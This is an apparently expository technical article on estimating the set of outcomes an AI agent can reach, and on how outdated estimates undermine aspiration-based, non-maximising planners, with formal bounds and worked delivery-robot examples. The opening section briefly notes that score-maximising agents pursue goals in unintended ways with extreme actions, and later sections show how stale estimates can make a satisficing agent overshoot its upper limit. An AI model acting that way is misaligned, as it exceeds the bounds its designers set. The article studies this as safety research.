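# Outdated estimates of what an AI agent can attain, as the agent learns or its environment changes

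## What is an estimated reachable set, and what does it depend on?

An agent's reachable set is the set of outcomes it can bring about from a given state, within a stated budget and to a stated standard of success. Examples include the delivery rounds a robot can finish on one battery charge, or the jobs a software agent can finish in an hour with a web browser. Control engineers compute these sets to check that cars, robots and power systems stay out of dangerous states. Reachable sets also matter in AI safety research, where some proposals for safer agents set the goal as a region of acceptable outcomes instead of a score to maximize. Such a goal is useful only if the agent can reach that region.

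People have to estimate an agent's reachable set because they can't observe it directly. Each estimate is for one agent, in one environment, with one set of tools, and it stays the same even as the agent keeps learning or the environment changes.

Some researchers set an agent's goal as a region because they distrust maximisation. SatisfIA's *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, the opening post of a project on agents that do not maximise an objective, argues that people have never agreed on a function that would be safe to maximise. If they did agree, they might fail to write it in a form that a machine can compute, and might then be unable to verify that the machine follows it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) raises a narrower worry, that an agent maximising a score often does so in an unintended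 way, with extreme or nonsensical actions. The paper instead gives the agent an aspiration, which is a region of acceptable expected totals, with nothing to maximise. One of its examples is an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than a euro each.

None of this establishes that agents with aspirations are safe, and SatisfIA describes its work as exploratory. Another drawback is that an agent with an aspiration has to know whether the region it is aiming for overlaps with what it can attain. A maximiser doesn't need to know its limits, because it just tries to get as much as it can.

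### Environment, policy, checkpoint

The usual formal model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness and memory of what has happened so far. In most learning agents, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's parameters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those parameters at one point in training, so each checkpoint determines a policy.

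With these pieces the reachable set can carry all its indices openly. Write $T$ for the transition probabilities, $A$ for the available actions, $\Pi$ for a class of policies, $H$ for the budget in steps and $c$ for the required probability of success. Then

$$R(s;\,T,A,\Pi,H,c)=\{\,g:\ \text{some } \pi\in\Pi \text{ attains } g \text{ from } s \text{ within } H \text{ steps with probability} \ge c\,\}.$$

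Each index can change after the estimate is made. $T$ changes when a road floods or a website alters its login page. $A$ changes when the agent gains or loses a tool. For a language model, $A$ depends on the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. $H$ can stand for time, money or computation instead of steps. Whoever makes the estimate chooses the threshold $c$, and people who quote such estimates tend to forget it. The state $s$ changes with every action, but an estimate that covers all the states the agent may pass through does not become outdated for that reason alone.

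The class $\Pi$ needs the most care because it determines which of two easily confused sets we get. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), a theoretical study of decision problems with several payoffs, defines the set of expected payoffs relative to a chosen class of strategies, and reachable sets can be defined the same way. If $\Pi$ contains every policy, the result is the best-case reachable set. Training cannot change this set because it doesn't depend on learned parameters. If $\Pi$ contains only the current checkpoint's policy, the result is the agent's reachable set, which may change with every round of training.

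The agent's set always lies inside the best-case set. If the old actions still work as before, a new tool can only enlarge the best-case set, because policies that don't use the tool are still available. The agent's set may not change until the agent learns what the tool is for. A stricter threshold can only shrink either set. Training can both add outcomes to the agent's set and remove others.

### The feasibility set

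Dima and colleagues use a version of the best-case set whose outcomes are vectors of numbers. The designer picks $d$ evaluation metrics, such as parcels delivered and energy used. Each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ changes the metrics by $f(s,a,s')$, and the Total is the sum of these changes over an episode. Every policy has an expected Total, which is a point in $d$-dimensional space. The feasibility set $\mathcal{V}(s)$ contains the points for all policies that start from $s$, and $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ contains the points for those that start from $s$ with action $a$.

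This definition differs from those in the literature on optimising several objectives because more of a metric is not always better. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, a vector is achievable if some strategy does at least that well on every component, so every point below an attainable point also counts as achievable. That suits someone who wants as much as possible of each metric, but it is the wrong test for an agent that must land inside a region with an upper limit.

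Dima and colleagues assume a finite environment in which no state recurs, which allows a calculation backwards from the end. At a terminal state nothing more can happen, so the feasibility set there is $\{0\}$. Everywhere else two equations apply:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a)(s')\,\bigl(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal{V}(s')\bigr),$$

$$\mathcal{V}(s)=\bigcup_{p}\ \sum_{a}p(a)\,\mathcal{Q}(s,a).$$

Adding two sets here means adding every member of one to every member of the other. In the equation for $\mathcal{Q}$, the environment determines the next state, so the equation averages the sets for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In the equation for $\mathcal{V}$, the agent chooses the action, so the equation takes the union over every probability distribution $p$ on the agent's actions. Together, the equations have the same form as the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning,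 with a union in place of the maximum.

In a made-up example, a robot starts at a depot, and the only metric is the number of parcels it delivers. The main road always takes it to the delivery district. The tunnel takes it there half the time, and otherwise the robot breaks down and the episode ends with nothing delivered. In the district, it can drop a small load of 4 parcels or a large load of 10. Working backwards, we start with the district, whose feasibility set is $[4,10]$ because the robot can get any expected total in that range by randomising between loads. This set stays the same if the robot takes the main road and is halved to $[2,5]$ if it takes the tunnel. The robot can also randomise between routes, so the depot's feasibility set is $[2,10]$.

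With one metric, the set is the interval from the value of a minimising policy to that of a maximising one. With more metrics, it is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Dima and colleagues prove that the corners come from policies that use no memory or randomness. For any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one that visits each state and takes each action as often as the original does, and so has the same expected Total. Each corner is the set's extreme point in some direction, and a deterministic policy can reach it. The robot has four memoryless deterministic policies, worth 2, 4, 5 and 10 parcels, so its set is $[2,10]$. A reachable set therefore depends only on the environment and the metrics.

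*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that long-term returns also form a convex polytope when later rewards count for less. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a planner who is uncertain about the environment and records a policy's return under each of several candidate models. If the models share their transition probabilities, the attainable vectors of returns form a polytope. If the probabilities may differ, the theorem still guarantees that the set is compact and convex, but not that it has finitely many corners, so the planner may have to store an approximation.

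### Goals above a threshold of competence

Expected totals suit a planner with a model of its environment. Many learning agents have no such model, and their goals come as sentences. For these the natural quantity is competence, the probability that the present policy achieves a given goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for language model agents as the chance of fulfilling an instruction from a given starting state within $H$ steps, and they index the policy by the number $t$ of training episodes behind it. (Their method for learning to predict this quantity belongs with other competence estimators, further on.) A threshold turns competence into a set:

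$$R_t(c)=\{\,g:\ \mathbb{P}_{\pi^t}(g)\ge c\,\}.$$

This is the agent's reachable set in the strict sense, and a special case connects it to the feasibility set. If a metric is 1 when the episode ends with the goal achieved and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of success, and the top of the feasibility interval is the highest competence any policy could have.

Suppose a checkpoint has competence 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30 on goals A, B and C. The reachable set contains only A at a threshold of 0.9, and both A and B at a threshold of 0.5. Further training changes the competence values to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.30. The set at 0.5 stays the same, but the set at 0.9 now contains B instead of A. Someone who tracked only the number of goals in the set would miss this change, because the number is still one.

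Competence also has to be estimated from trials, and the estimate is noisy. An agent with a true success rate of 85 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 trials, and so of passing a 90 per cent threshold that its true rate does not meet.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Control theory often starts from a failure set, such as all positions in which two vehicles collide, and looks for the states from which the system will end up there. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which the system enters the failure set within the time horizon under the worst possible disturbance, even with the best possible control. Its notation has separate parameters for the strength of the controls, the strength of the disturbance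 and the failure set itself. According to the paper, safety assurances from this kind of analysis often assume that neither the system nor its surroundings change after deployment.

A safety value function is a function of the state whose sign says whether failure can still be avoided. In the version of Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, which has no disturbance, it is

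$$V_s(x)=\sup_{u}\ \min_{\tau\ge 0}\ l(x(\tau)),$$

where $l$ is typically the distance to the failure set, negative inside it. For each control signal $u$, take the closest approach to failure along the whole trajectory; then take the control signal for which that closest approach is farthest away. If the value is zero or more, some control keeps the system safe for good. If it is negative, none does. Like the feasibility set, this is a best-case object: it depends on the dynamics and the limits of the controls, not on what a particular controller has learned.

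### Inner and outer estimates

Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* that exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases, even for linear systems. Engineers therefore use an inner estimate, which contains only attainable outcomes, and an outer estimate, which contains every attainable outcome and possibly others. A system is safe if the outer estimate contains no unsafe states, and unsafe if the inner estimate contains any.

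The inner estimate is the useful one for choosing a goal. Serry and Liu (2021) note in *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs* that any starting state inside an inner estimate of a target's backward reachable set is guaranteed to have an admissible control that reaches the target in the given time.

Dima and colleagues build their planner on inner estimates. For $d$ metrics, they take $d+1$ reference policies, compute the expected Total of each, and use the simplex spanned by these points, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Everything in the simplex is attainable because the agent can mix the reference policies. They choose the policies only to make the simplex contain a point of the aspiration, so much of the feasibility set may lie outside it. They could not prove how long the search for suitable policies takes, but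 their experiments suggest that the number of tries is proportional to the number of metrics. They also say that reinforcement learning could approximate the reference values when no model is available. This would weaken the guarantee that everything in the simplex is attainable, since a corner with a slightly wrong value may lie outside the feasibility set.

An estimate can wrongly include an outcome that the agent cannot attain, or leave out one that it can. The only errors in a true inner estimate are omissions, and the only errors in a true outer estimate are false inclusions. An estimate from noisy trials will usually have some of each.

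The standard measure of the gap between two sets is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other:

$$d_H(X,Y)=\max\Bigl\{\sup_{x\in X}\inf_{y\in Y}\lVert x-y\rVert,\ \ \sup_{y\in Y}\inf_{x\in X}\lVert x-y\rVert\Bigr\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between two intervals is the larger of the gaps at their ends. It does not distinguish omissions from false listings. The intervals $[2,7]$ and $[2,13]$ are both at distance 3 from the robot's true set $[2,10]$, but the first leaves out attainable totals and the second includes impossible ones. The two terms inside the maximum measure these errors separately, which is a reason to report both. Goals stated as sentences have no obvious distance between them, so one can instead count the goals that appear in only one of the two sets.

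### Estimation error and staleness

Let $E$ be the estimate, $R_0$ the true set when somebody made it, and $R_1$ the true set now. The Hausdorff distance obeys the triangle inequality, as Serry and Liu note, and so

$$d_H(E,R_1)\ \le\ d_H(E,R_0)+d_H(R_0,R_1).$$

The term $d_H(E,R_0)$ is the estimation error, which was present from the start. The term $d_H(R_0,R_1)$ is staleness, which would arise even if the original estimate had been perfect. Better methods and more trials reduce estimation error but not staleness.

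The sum is only an upper limit. Suppose the robot's planner has two reference policies. One takes the tunnel with the small load and is worth 2 parcels. The other takes the main road, chooses between the loads by coin toss, and is worth 7. The estimate is then $[2,7]$, a correct inner estimate with an estimation error of 3. The table shows what happens to this estimate under four later conditions.

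| Condition at the depot now | True set now | Staleness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | $[2,10]$ | 0 | 3 |
| The large load falls to 7 parcels | $[2,7]$ | 3 | 0 |
| The large load rises to 13 parcels | $[2,13]$ | 3 | 6 |
| The main road closes | $[2,5]$ | 5 | 2 |

When the large load falls to 7, the two errors happen to cancel and the old estimate is exactly right. When the load rises by the same amount, the errors add up in full. The closed road is the worst case. The total error drops from 3 to 2, but the estimate is no longer an inner one. The planner used to overlook totals between 7 and 10 that the robot could reach, and now it treats totals between 5 and 7 as reachable when they are not.

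In practice nobody observes $R_0$ or $R_1$, only an old estimate and perhaps a new one, $E'$. Two applications of the same inequality give

$$d_H(R_0,R_1)\ \ge\ d_H(E,E')-d_H(E,R_0)-d_H(E',R_1).$$

Suppose two estimates of the reachable set differ by 5 parcels. If each may be off by up to 3, the errors could account for the whole difference, and the true set may not have changed. If each is off by at most 1, the true set has changed by at least 3 parcels.

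## What goes wrong when an agent's goal is set from an outdated estimate?

Dima and colleagues' planner uses its estimate of the feasibility set at every step, not only when someone sets the goal, so an outdated estimate can do damage in several places.

### How the planner fulfils an aspiration

Before the episode starts, the planner works backwards through its model of the environment to compute the expected future Total of each of its $d+1$ reference policies, from every state and after every action. These values define a reference simplex $\mathcal{V}^{\mathcal{R}}(s)$ for each state $s$ and another, $\mathcal{Q}^{\mathcal{R}}(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in that state. After that, the planner uses only these stored inner estimates.

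During the episode, the planner carries an aspiration from step to step. In state $s$, this is a state-aspiration $\mathcal{E}$, a set of acceptable expected future Totals that lies inside $\mathcal{V}^{\mathcal{R}}(s)$. The planner then goes through four steps.

1. For each corner of the state's simplex, it collects the actions whose own simplices lie between the aspiration and that corner. It picks one candidate from each collection, and one free candidate from all the available actions.
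2. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the aspiration, and shrinks it if necessary, until the copy fits inside that action's simplex. The result is the candidate's action-aspiration.
3. It looks for probabilities that make the average of the action-aspirations fall inside the state-aspiration, with as much probability as possible on the free candidate. Then it draws an action.
4. The action leads to a new state $s'$. The planner turns the action-aspiration into a state-aspiration for $s'$ and starts again.

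The safety benefit is supposed to come from the free candidate. The planner can choose it for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as avoiding side effects, because the other candidates will bring the average back to the aspiration.

Step 4 uses a tracing map, which sends each corner of the action's simplex to the matching corner of the next state's simplex and interpolates in between. Suppose the delivery robot has an aspiration of 3 parcels and has drawn the tunnel. The tunnel's interval is $[2,5]$, so 3 is a third of the way up. If the robot gets through, the interval in the district is $[4,10]$, and its new aspiration is 6, again a third of the way up. If it breaks down, the only possible future total is 0, so its new aspiration is 0. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 3, which matches the original aspiration.

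In general the aspirations have to meet two conditions:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\mathcal{E}_a\subseteq\mathcal{E},\qquad \sum_{s'}T(s,a)(s')\bigl(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal{E}_{s'}\bigr)\subseteq\mathcal{E}_a.$$

The left condition covers the agent's choice of action, and the right one covers the environment's response. The planner also keeps every aspiration inside the simplex for its state or action. Therefore, if the first aspiration is feasible, all later ones are too.

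The guarantee follows by working back from the end. At a terminal state the only feasible future Total is 0, so the aspiration there is $\{0\}$ and the agent fulfils it by doing nothing. If the agent fulfils its aspirations in all the possible next states, the right-hand condition ensures that it fulfils the action-aspiration, and the left-hand condition then ensures that it fulfils the aspiration in the state before. Repeating this argument back to the first state shows that the agent fulfils its initial aspiration.

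### Where the proof relies on the model

The right-hand condition contains the transition probabilities $T$ and the changes $f$ in the metrics, and the proof assumes both are correct. The planner can't confirm this from a single episode, because it averages over all possible next states but observes only one of them. To save computing time, Dima and colleagues wait to see which state comes next and compute the aspiration only for that state.

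Suppose the tunnel has deteriorated since someone built the model, and the robot now gets through only a quarter of the time. With an aspiration of 3, it still draws the tunnel and aims for 6 parcels in the district, but its true expected total is now 1.5. The tunnel can no longer yield more than 2.5 on average under any plan, although the robot could still average 3 by using the main road part of the time. Every feasibility check still passes, because 3 lies in the stored interval $[2,5]$ and 6 lies in $[4,10]$. The invariant holds for the stored simplices but no longer for the real feasibility sets.

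The proof also depends on correct reference values, since they are the corners of the simplices. If the large load has fallen from 10 parcels to 7, the stored interval for the depot still reaches 10, so the planner will accept an aspiration of 9, which the robot cannot fulfil.

The algorithm does not correct such errors along the way, because the tracing map depends only on stored values and the next aspiration does not depend on how much the agent has actually gained. An agent that gains less than the model predicts carries on as if it were on target, and the shortfalls add up. A change would be hard to miss if it put the agent in a state that the model does not contain, because the agent would have no stored simplex there and no aspiration to continue with.

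The planner recomputes the simplices for each episode, which takes computation proportional to the number of possible transitions. This keeps the simplices as recent as the model they come from, but recomputing them from an old model gives the same simplices as before.

### One decision, worked through

A single decision is enough to show the size of the harm. Suppose one action yields 10 and another yields 0. The agent aims for an expected total of 5, so it takes each action with probability one half. Then the first action's yield changes, but the agent keeps the same probabilities.

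| First action now yields, on average | True feasibility set | Total from the old mix | Probability of the first action that would give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $[0,10]$ | 5 | 1/2 |
| 6 | $[0,6]$ | 3 | 5/6 |
| 20 | $[0,20]$ | 10 | 1/4 |

In both changed cases the goal is still attainable, and the agent misses it only because its estimate is out of date. But no policy can reach an aspiration of 8 when the first action yields 6. The old mix for 8 takes the first action four times in five and gives 4.8, less than the 6 the agent could have had by always taking that action. An up-to-date estimate would have shown in advance that someone needed to choose another goal.

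For an aspiration $e$, an estimated yield $h$ and a true yield $h'$, the old mix gives $eh'/h$. The miss is

$$\left|\frac{eh'}{h}-e\right|=\frac{e}{h}\,|h'-h|.$$

Here $|h'-h|$ is the staleness, and $e/h$ is the probability of taking the first action. The same staleness therefore hurts an agent more when its aspiration is high. The maximum staleness depends on how far a change in the environment moves the set, and there are mathematical bounds on that distance.

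Replacing the single target with an interval helps somewhat. With an aspiration of 4 to 6, the half-and-half mix stays acceptable as long as the first action yields between 8 and 12. But the planner may take the first action just 40 per cent of the time because the second one is safer, and this uses up the interval's margin for an outdated estimate. The expected total is then exactly 4, so any fall in the first action's yield takes it below the range.

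Shrinkage and growth both do harm, but growth is the bigger problem for the SatisfIA research programme, which hopes that aspirations will make extreme actions less likely. In the last row of the table, an agent with a goal of 5 gets 10, the most a maximiser could have got when the estimate was made. One of SatisfIA's examples is a climate management system that has to keep warming between zero and two degrees. Falling short of a parcel quota is a nuisance, but a system that has twice its intended effect on the climate does what the upper limit was meant to prevent.

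The overshoot arises when an action already in the mix becomes stronger. If the agent instead gains a new tool and its old actions work as before, the old mix still gives 5.

New tools can still undermine the planner's other safeguards. Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria for choosing among candidate actions, and one of them, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it malfunctioned or tried to. Formally, it is the entropy of the future under the policy that makes this entropy largest, and the planner computes it by

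$$H(s)=\log\sum_a \exp H(s,a).$$

If a state has two actions, each leading with certainty to a different final state, then $H(s)=\log 2$. With two more such actions, the value doubles to $\log 4$. A planner still using the old action list would compute $\log 2$ and underestimate the state's potential for disorder.

Re-estimating the attainable set does not solve the problem if the goal is defined as a fraction of what is attainable, because the goal then changes with the estimate. "Half of the possible range" meant 5 when the range was $[0,10]$, and it means 10 once a new estimate gives $[0,20]$. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, started with goals of roughly this kind. At each step, the agent aimed for a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its lowest estimated action value to its highest. However, $\lambda$ did not reliably predict the agent's return. When actions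 affected only the reward, the return rose linearly with $\lambda$. In a small environment where actions also affected the next state, the return was $20\lambda^2$, so an agent with $\lambda = 1/2$ got a quarter of the maximum. Dumas therefore switched to absolute targets, which do not change when the range grows.

### When a person chooses from an old list

A person may also use the estimate directly, as a list of options to choose from. In the *roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, a plan for building safer AI by keeping its parts separate, people say how desirable they find possible future states. A planner then uses those judgements and a learned model of the world. The plan is much broader than aspirations, but it too depends on which futures people get to consider.

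A manager might set a delivery robot's goal from last month's list of what it can do in an afternoon. The list offers 7 parcels by a quiet route or 10 by a route past a school, and she picks the quiet route. But a new path has since opened that would let the robot deliver 10 parcels without going near the school. The robot delivers the 7 she asked for, 3 fewer than it could have, and no failed delivery will reveal the shortfall. If the list instead included something the robot can no longer do, the mistake would be discovered once somebody ordered it.

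Leaving out an upper bound can also cause problems when an estimate becomes outdated. Someone who sees that an agent can attain at most 10 may ask for "at least 5" without setting a maximum, because the environment seems to supply one. If the agent later becomes able to attain 20, the same instruction permits 20. Dima and colleagues' format gives some protection because the goal is an interval from 5 to the maximum in the model, so the instruction still includes the bound of 10 after the change. However, the agent still has to know what its actions now yield to stay within that bound.

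Some outcomes may also become possible only after people have rated the others, so the designer needs a default rating for them. A neutral default could let the planner choose an outcome that people would have rejected, while banning all unrated outcomes would exclude improvements as well as dangers.

### Learned estimates and the 2023 experiments

The planner assumes it has been given a good model, and Dima and colleagues say little about what to do when the model is imperfect. They suggest, but do not test, that the agent could explore, for example by favouring actions from which it expects to learn a lot. They list this among the criteria for choosing the free candidate.

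They are more optimistic about learning the reference values by trial and error, because preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest it works. Each new estimate would need one round of learning for every reference policy tried, and in their simulations the average number of tries stayed below $2d+1$. But the simulations used known models, so they don't show how accurate learned values would be.

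Dumas's experiments from the previous year show why accurate estimates matter. Working under Jobst Heitzig, who leads SatisfIA, he adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the expected return $Q(s,a)$ after each action. Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest value, whereas Dumas's agent mixes actions so that their average value equals its target. He compared two ways of carrying the target forward.

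A hard update subtracts the reward just received from the target. This is simple, but it can leave the agent with a target it cannot meet, even when it knows the rewards perfectly. In one example, the target is 10, and the first action is equally likely to bring 15 or 1. After 15, the agent would need to lose 5, which is impossible, so it finishes with 15. After 1, it collects the missing 9 and finishes with 10. Its average is therefore 12.5, which is above the target.

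Aspiration rescaling avoids this by placing the new target at the right relative position between the lowest and highest values attainable from the next state, much as the tracing map does. But the agent has to accurately learn three sets of values that depend on one another. Dumas points out that a maximiser needs much less, because it chooses well whenever its values rank the actions correctly. In the table above, the first action is better in all three rows, so a maximiser with the old estimate would choose correctly each time. Giving up maximisation therefore makes an agent more dependent on an accurate and current estimate.

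Dumas tested his agents in three small environments: repeated choices among slot machines with noisy payouts, a boat race on a grid, and an empty room with a goal in one corner. He scaled the rewards so that a maximiser would get 1, and averaged most results over ten training runs. Hard updates gave more stable results than rescaling, and when he blended the two, the agents came closest to their targets with little or no rescaling.

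Part of the trouble was that the learned values were too low, which on the slot machines made the rescaling agent underestimate what it could attain. Dumas changed the update rule to compensate, and the agent then began its episodes by taking the maximising actions, whatever its target. *aspiration based q learning*, his post on the same work, reports that the agent overshot by a wide margin, then learned to avoid rewards late in the episode, and that its average return eventually fell to roughly the target.

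These values were too low because learning was unfinished, which is estimation error rather than staleness. But an old estimate is also too low once the set of what the agent can attain has grown. In Dumas's pseudocode, if the target exceeds every estimated value, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it estimates that its best action yields 6, its target is 8, and the action in fact yields 20. The agent will take that action every time and get 20, so it maximises even though it was designed not to. Dima and colleagues' planner would not start with such a target, because the target lies outside the planner's reference simplex.

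The hard update has an advantage when the estimate is old, because it counts what the agent actually receives. In a ten-round version of the worked example, the target is 50 in total and the first action's yield has grown from 10 to 20. An agent that subtracts the predicted 10 each time takes the first action five times and ends with 100, while one that subtracts the actual 20 stops after three times, with 60. If the yield has instead fallen to 6, the agent that subtracts predicted yields ends with 30. The agent that subtracts actual yields can average about 47 if it takes the first action early, but it also ends with only 30 if it leaves that action to the last five rounds.

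Dumas's last variant trained one agent to supply the lower values and another to supply the upper values. After 100,000 training steps on the slot machines and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, the estimates had improved enough for rescaling to match the hard update. So an agent's behaviour can stop changing well before its estimate of that behaviour's value is accurate. The variant did poorly in the empty room, possibly because the two agents had learned from different parts of it, though Dumas did not check this explanation.

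All of this comes from a two-month internship, which Dumas describes as his first project in reinforcement learning. Heitzig's group later switched to planning with a given model, partly because the learning algorithms had caused more problems than the aspirations had. The switch made it possible to prove guarantees but did not settle how to keep the model up to date.

No published study appears to have measured staleness in an agent of this kind, for example by changing the environment after the estimate and recording how far the agent lands from its goal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) uses a fairly similar method. Its agent prioritises reaching an aspiration level over maximising its return, and adjusts how much it explores according to how much of the target it has achieved. However, the method does not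 estimate a reachable set.

Game theorists use "aspiration" for a threshold at which a player stops looking for something better. Even noisy measurements of payoffs, a simpler problem than outdated estimates, had been dealt with in only one earlier line of work on aspiration-based learning, according to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025). That work had every player hold a fixed action during synchronised periods of exploration. Control engineering offers more direct evidence, including a simulated collision caused by an outdated safety set.

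## How far does a change in the environment move the set?

When outcomes are expected totals, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how far a change in the environment can move the feasibility set. The calculation uses only the number of steps in an episode and the size of the shift in the transition probabilities. When the set consists of goals instead, a tiny change in the environment can remove many of them at once.

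### One direction at a time

The calculation measures a convex set by how far it extends in each direction. For a direction $u$, which is a vector of length 1, the support function gives that extent:

$$h_X(u)=\max_{x\in X}u\cdot x.$$

The Hausdorff distance between two closed, bounded convex sets is the largest difference between their support functions:

$$d_H(X,Y)=\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\,\lvert h_X(u)-h_Y(u)\rvert.$$

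With one metric, the only directions are up and down, so the distance is again the larger of the gaps at the interval's two ends.

Finding how far a feasibility set extends in a direction $u$ is an ordinary problem with a single reward, $u\cdot f$. The farthest point in that direction belongs to a policy that maximises the expected total of this reward, which Dima and colleagues use in their proof about the set's corners. This maximisation is only a way of measuring the set, and the agent itself doesn't have to maximise anything.

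If the new environment changes every policy's expected reward by at most $\delta$, then the best attainable reward also changes by at most $\delta$. The best policy from the old environment loses at most $\delta$ in the new one, so the new best can't be more than $\delta$ lower. The same argument with the environments swapped shows that it can't be more than $\delta$ higher.

### The simulation lemma

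The simulation lemma limits how much a change in the environment can alter a single policy's return. Kearns and Singh proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to find out how accurate a learned model must be before an agent can plan with it. If two environments have the same $N$ states, and all their rewards and transition probabilities are close enough, every policy they consider earns nearly the same return over $T$ steps in both. To keep the difference below $\delta$, they require an accuracy of the order of $(\delta/(NTG))^2$, where $G$ is the largest possible $T$-step return.

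The number of states matters in this version because Kearns and Singh limit the error in each transition probability separately, and many small errors can add up. Later versions use the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the robot in the delivery example used to get through the tunnel half the time and now gets through a quarter of the time, the distance is 1/4.

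Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and the only metric grows by between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $D_k$ be the largest difference, over all policies and states, between the old and new expected totals with $k$ steps to go. Then

$$D_k\le \varepsilon k+D_{k-1},\qquad D_0=0.$$

The next step and everything after it are together worth between 0 and $k$. At worst, the change moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from a continuation worth $k$ to one worth nothing, which costs $\varepsilon k$. The term $D_{k-1}$ covers the effect of the change on later steps. Adding up all the steps gives

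$$D_H\le\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

Over 20 steps, a shift of 0.01 can move each end of the feasibility interval by at most 2.1, out of a possible total of 20. If the stored interval was $[5,15]$, every total from 7.1 to 12.9 is still attainable. If the agent keeps following a policy from before the change, that policy's expected total also changes by at most 2.1.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives almost the same formula, with $H-1$ in place of $H+1$. Its reward depends only on the current state and action. Dima and colleagues let a metric depend on the next state too, so a shift in the transitions also changes the expected gain at the current step. This adds at most $\varepsilon$ per step, or $\varepsilon H$ in total.

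If each of $d$ metrics grows by 0 to 1 per step, the combined reward $u\cdot f$ can vary by up to $\sqrt d$ in one step, and the bound is multiplied by $\sqrt d$. For two metrics, the bound rises from 2.1 to about 3.0.

### Why the horizon enters squared, and when it doesn't

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound, because a longer episode has more steps at which the shift can do harm, and harm at each step can spoil more of the steps that follow.

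Lobel and Parr describe an environment in which things do go this badly. It has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. Before the change, the agent cannot leave either state. After the change, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of slipping from the first state to the second. If the agent starts in the first state and each step's reward depends on the state in which the step ends, its expected total over 20 steps falls from 20 to 18.03.

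The loss of 1.97 is slightly less than 2.1 because an agent that has already slipped can't slip again. The simple bound ignores this, and for long horizons it ends up moving more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr track how much of the old and new distributions still overlaps. For metrics that depend on the next state, their finite-horizon bound becomes

$$H-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\bigr),$$

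which is exactly what the agent loses in the two-state environment. The table compares the two bounds for a shift of 0.01.

| Steps | Simple bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.97 | 10% |
| 40 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 37% |
| 200 | 201 | 114.3 | 57% |

The percentages use Lobel and Parr's bound. At 200 steps the simple bound is useless because it exceeds the largest total the agent could collect. If we know how fast $\varepsilon$ drifts, either bound could help us choose how often to re-estimate the set.

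According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Lobel and Parr's result means that a tighter analysis of the simulation gap won't improve the dependence on the horizon. This is true if we know only $H$ and $\varepsilon$. If we know more about the environment, we can often prove a much better bound, because the worst case requires several unfavorable conditions to hold at once.

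The loss can grow with the square of the horizon only if the change affects every step and the damage is permanent. If the change affects only the first step, the loss over 20 steps is at most $0.01\times 20=0.2$. If the agent never loses more than 2 units from a slip before it is back on course, the loss is at most $0.01\times 2$ per step, or 0.4 in total, and grows in proportion to the horizon.

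Finally, the policies at the edge of the set have to pass through the part of the environment that changed. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma using the shift averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits, so a change somewhere the policy never goes adds nothing to that average. For the delivery robot, when the tunnel's success rate drops from 1/2 to 1/4, the interval for taking the tunnel falls from $[2,5]$ to $[1,2.5]$. Its upper end moves by 2.5, which is the worst case of a quarter of 10 parcels. But the depot's interval changes only from $[2,10]$ to $[1,10]$. Its upper end stays at 10 because the policy that delivers 10 parcels uses the main road.

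### When a whole region of goals disappears

The bound covers expected totals. A set of goals above a success threshold can change abruptly even though the probabilities behind it change smoothly.

Suppose a robot delivers to 100 rooms, 40 in the near wing and 60 in the far wing, with one door between the wings. The door opens on 91 per cent of attempts, the robot has time for one attempt, and nothing else goes wrong. At a threshold of 90 per cent, all 100 rooms are in the best-case set. Then the card reader wears slightly, and the door opens on only 89 per cent of attempts. This shift of 0.02 lowers the best success probability for each far room by 0.02, but the set shrinks from 100 rooms to 40.

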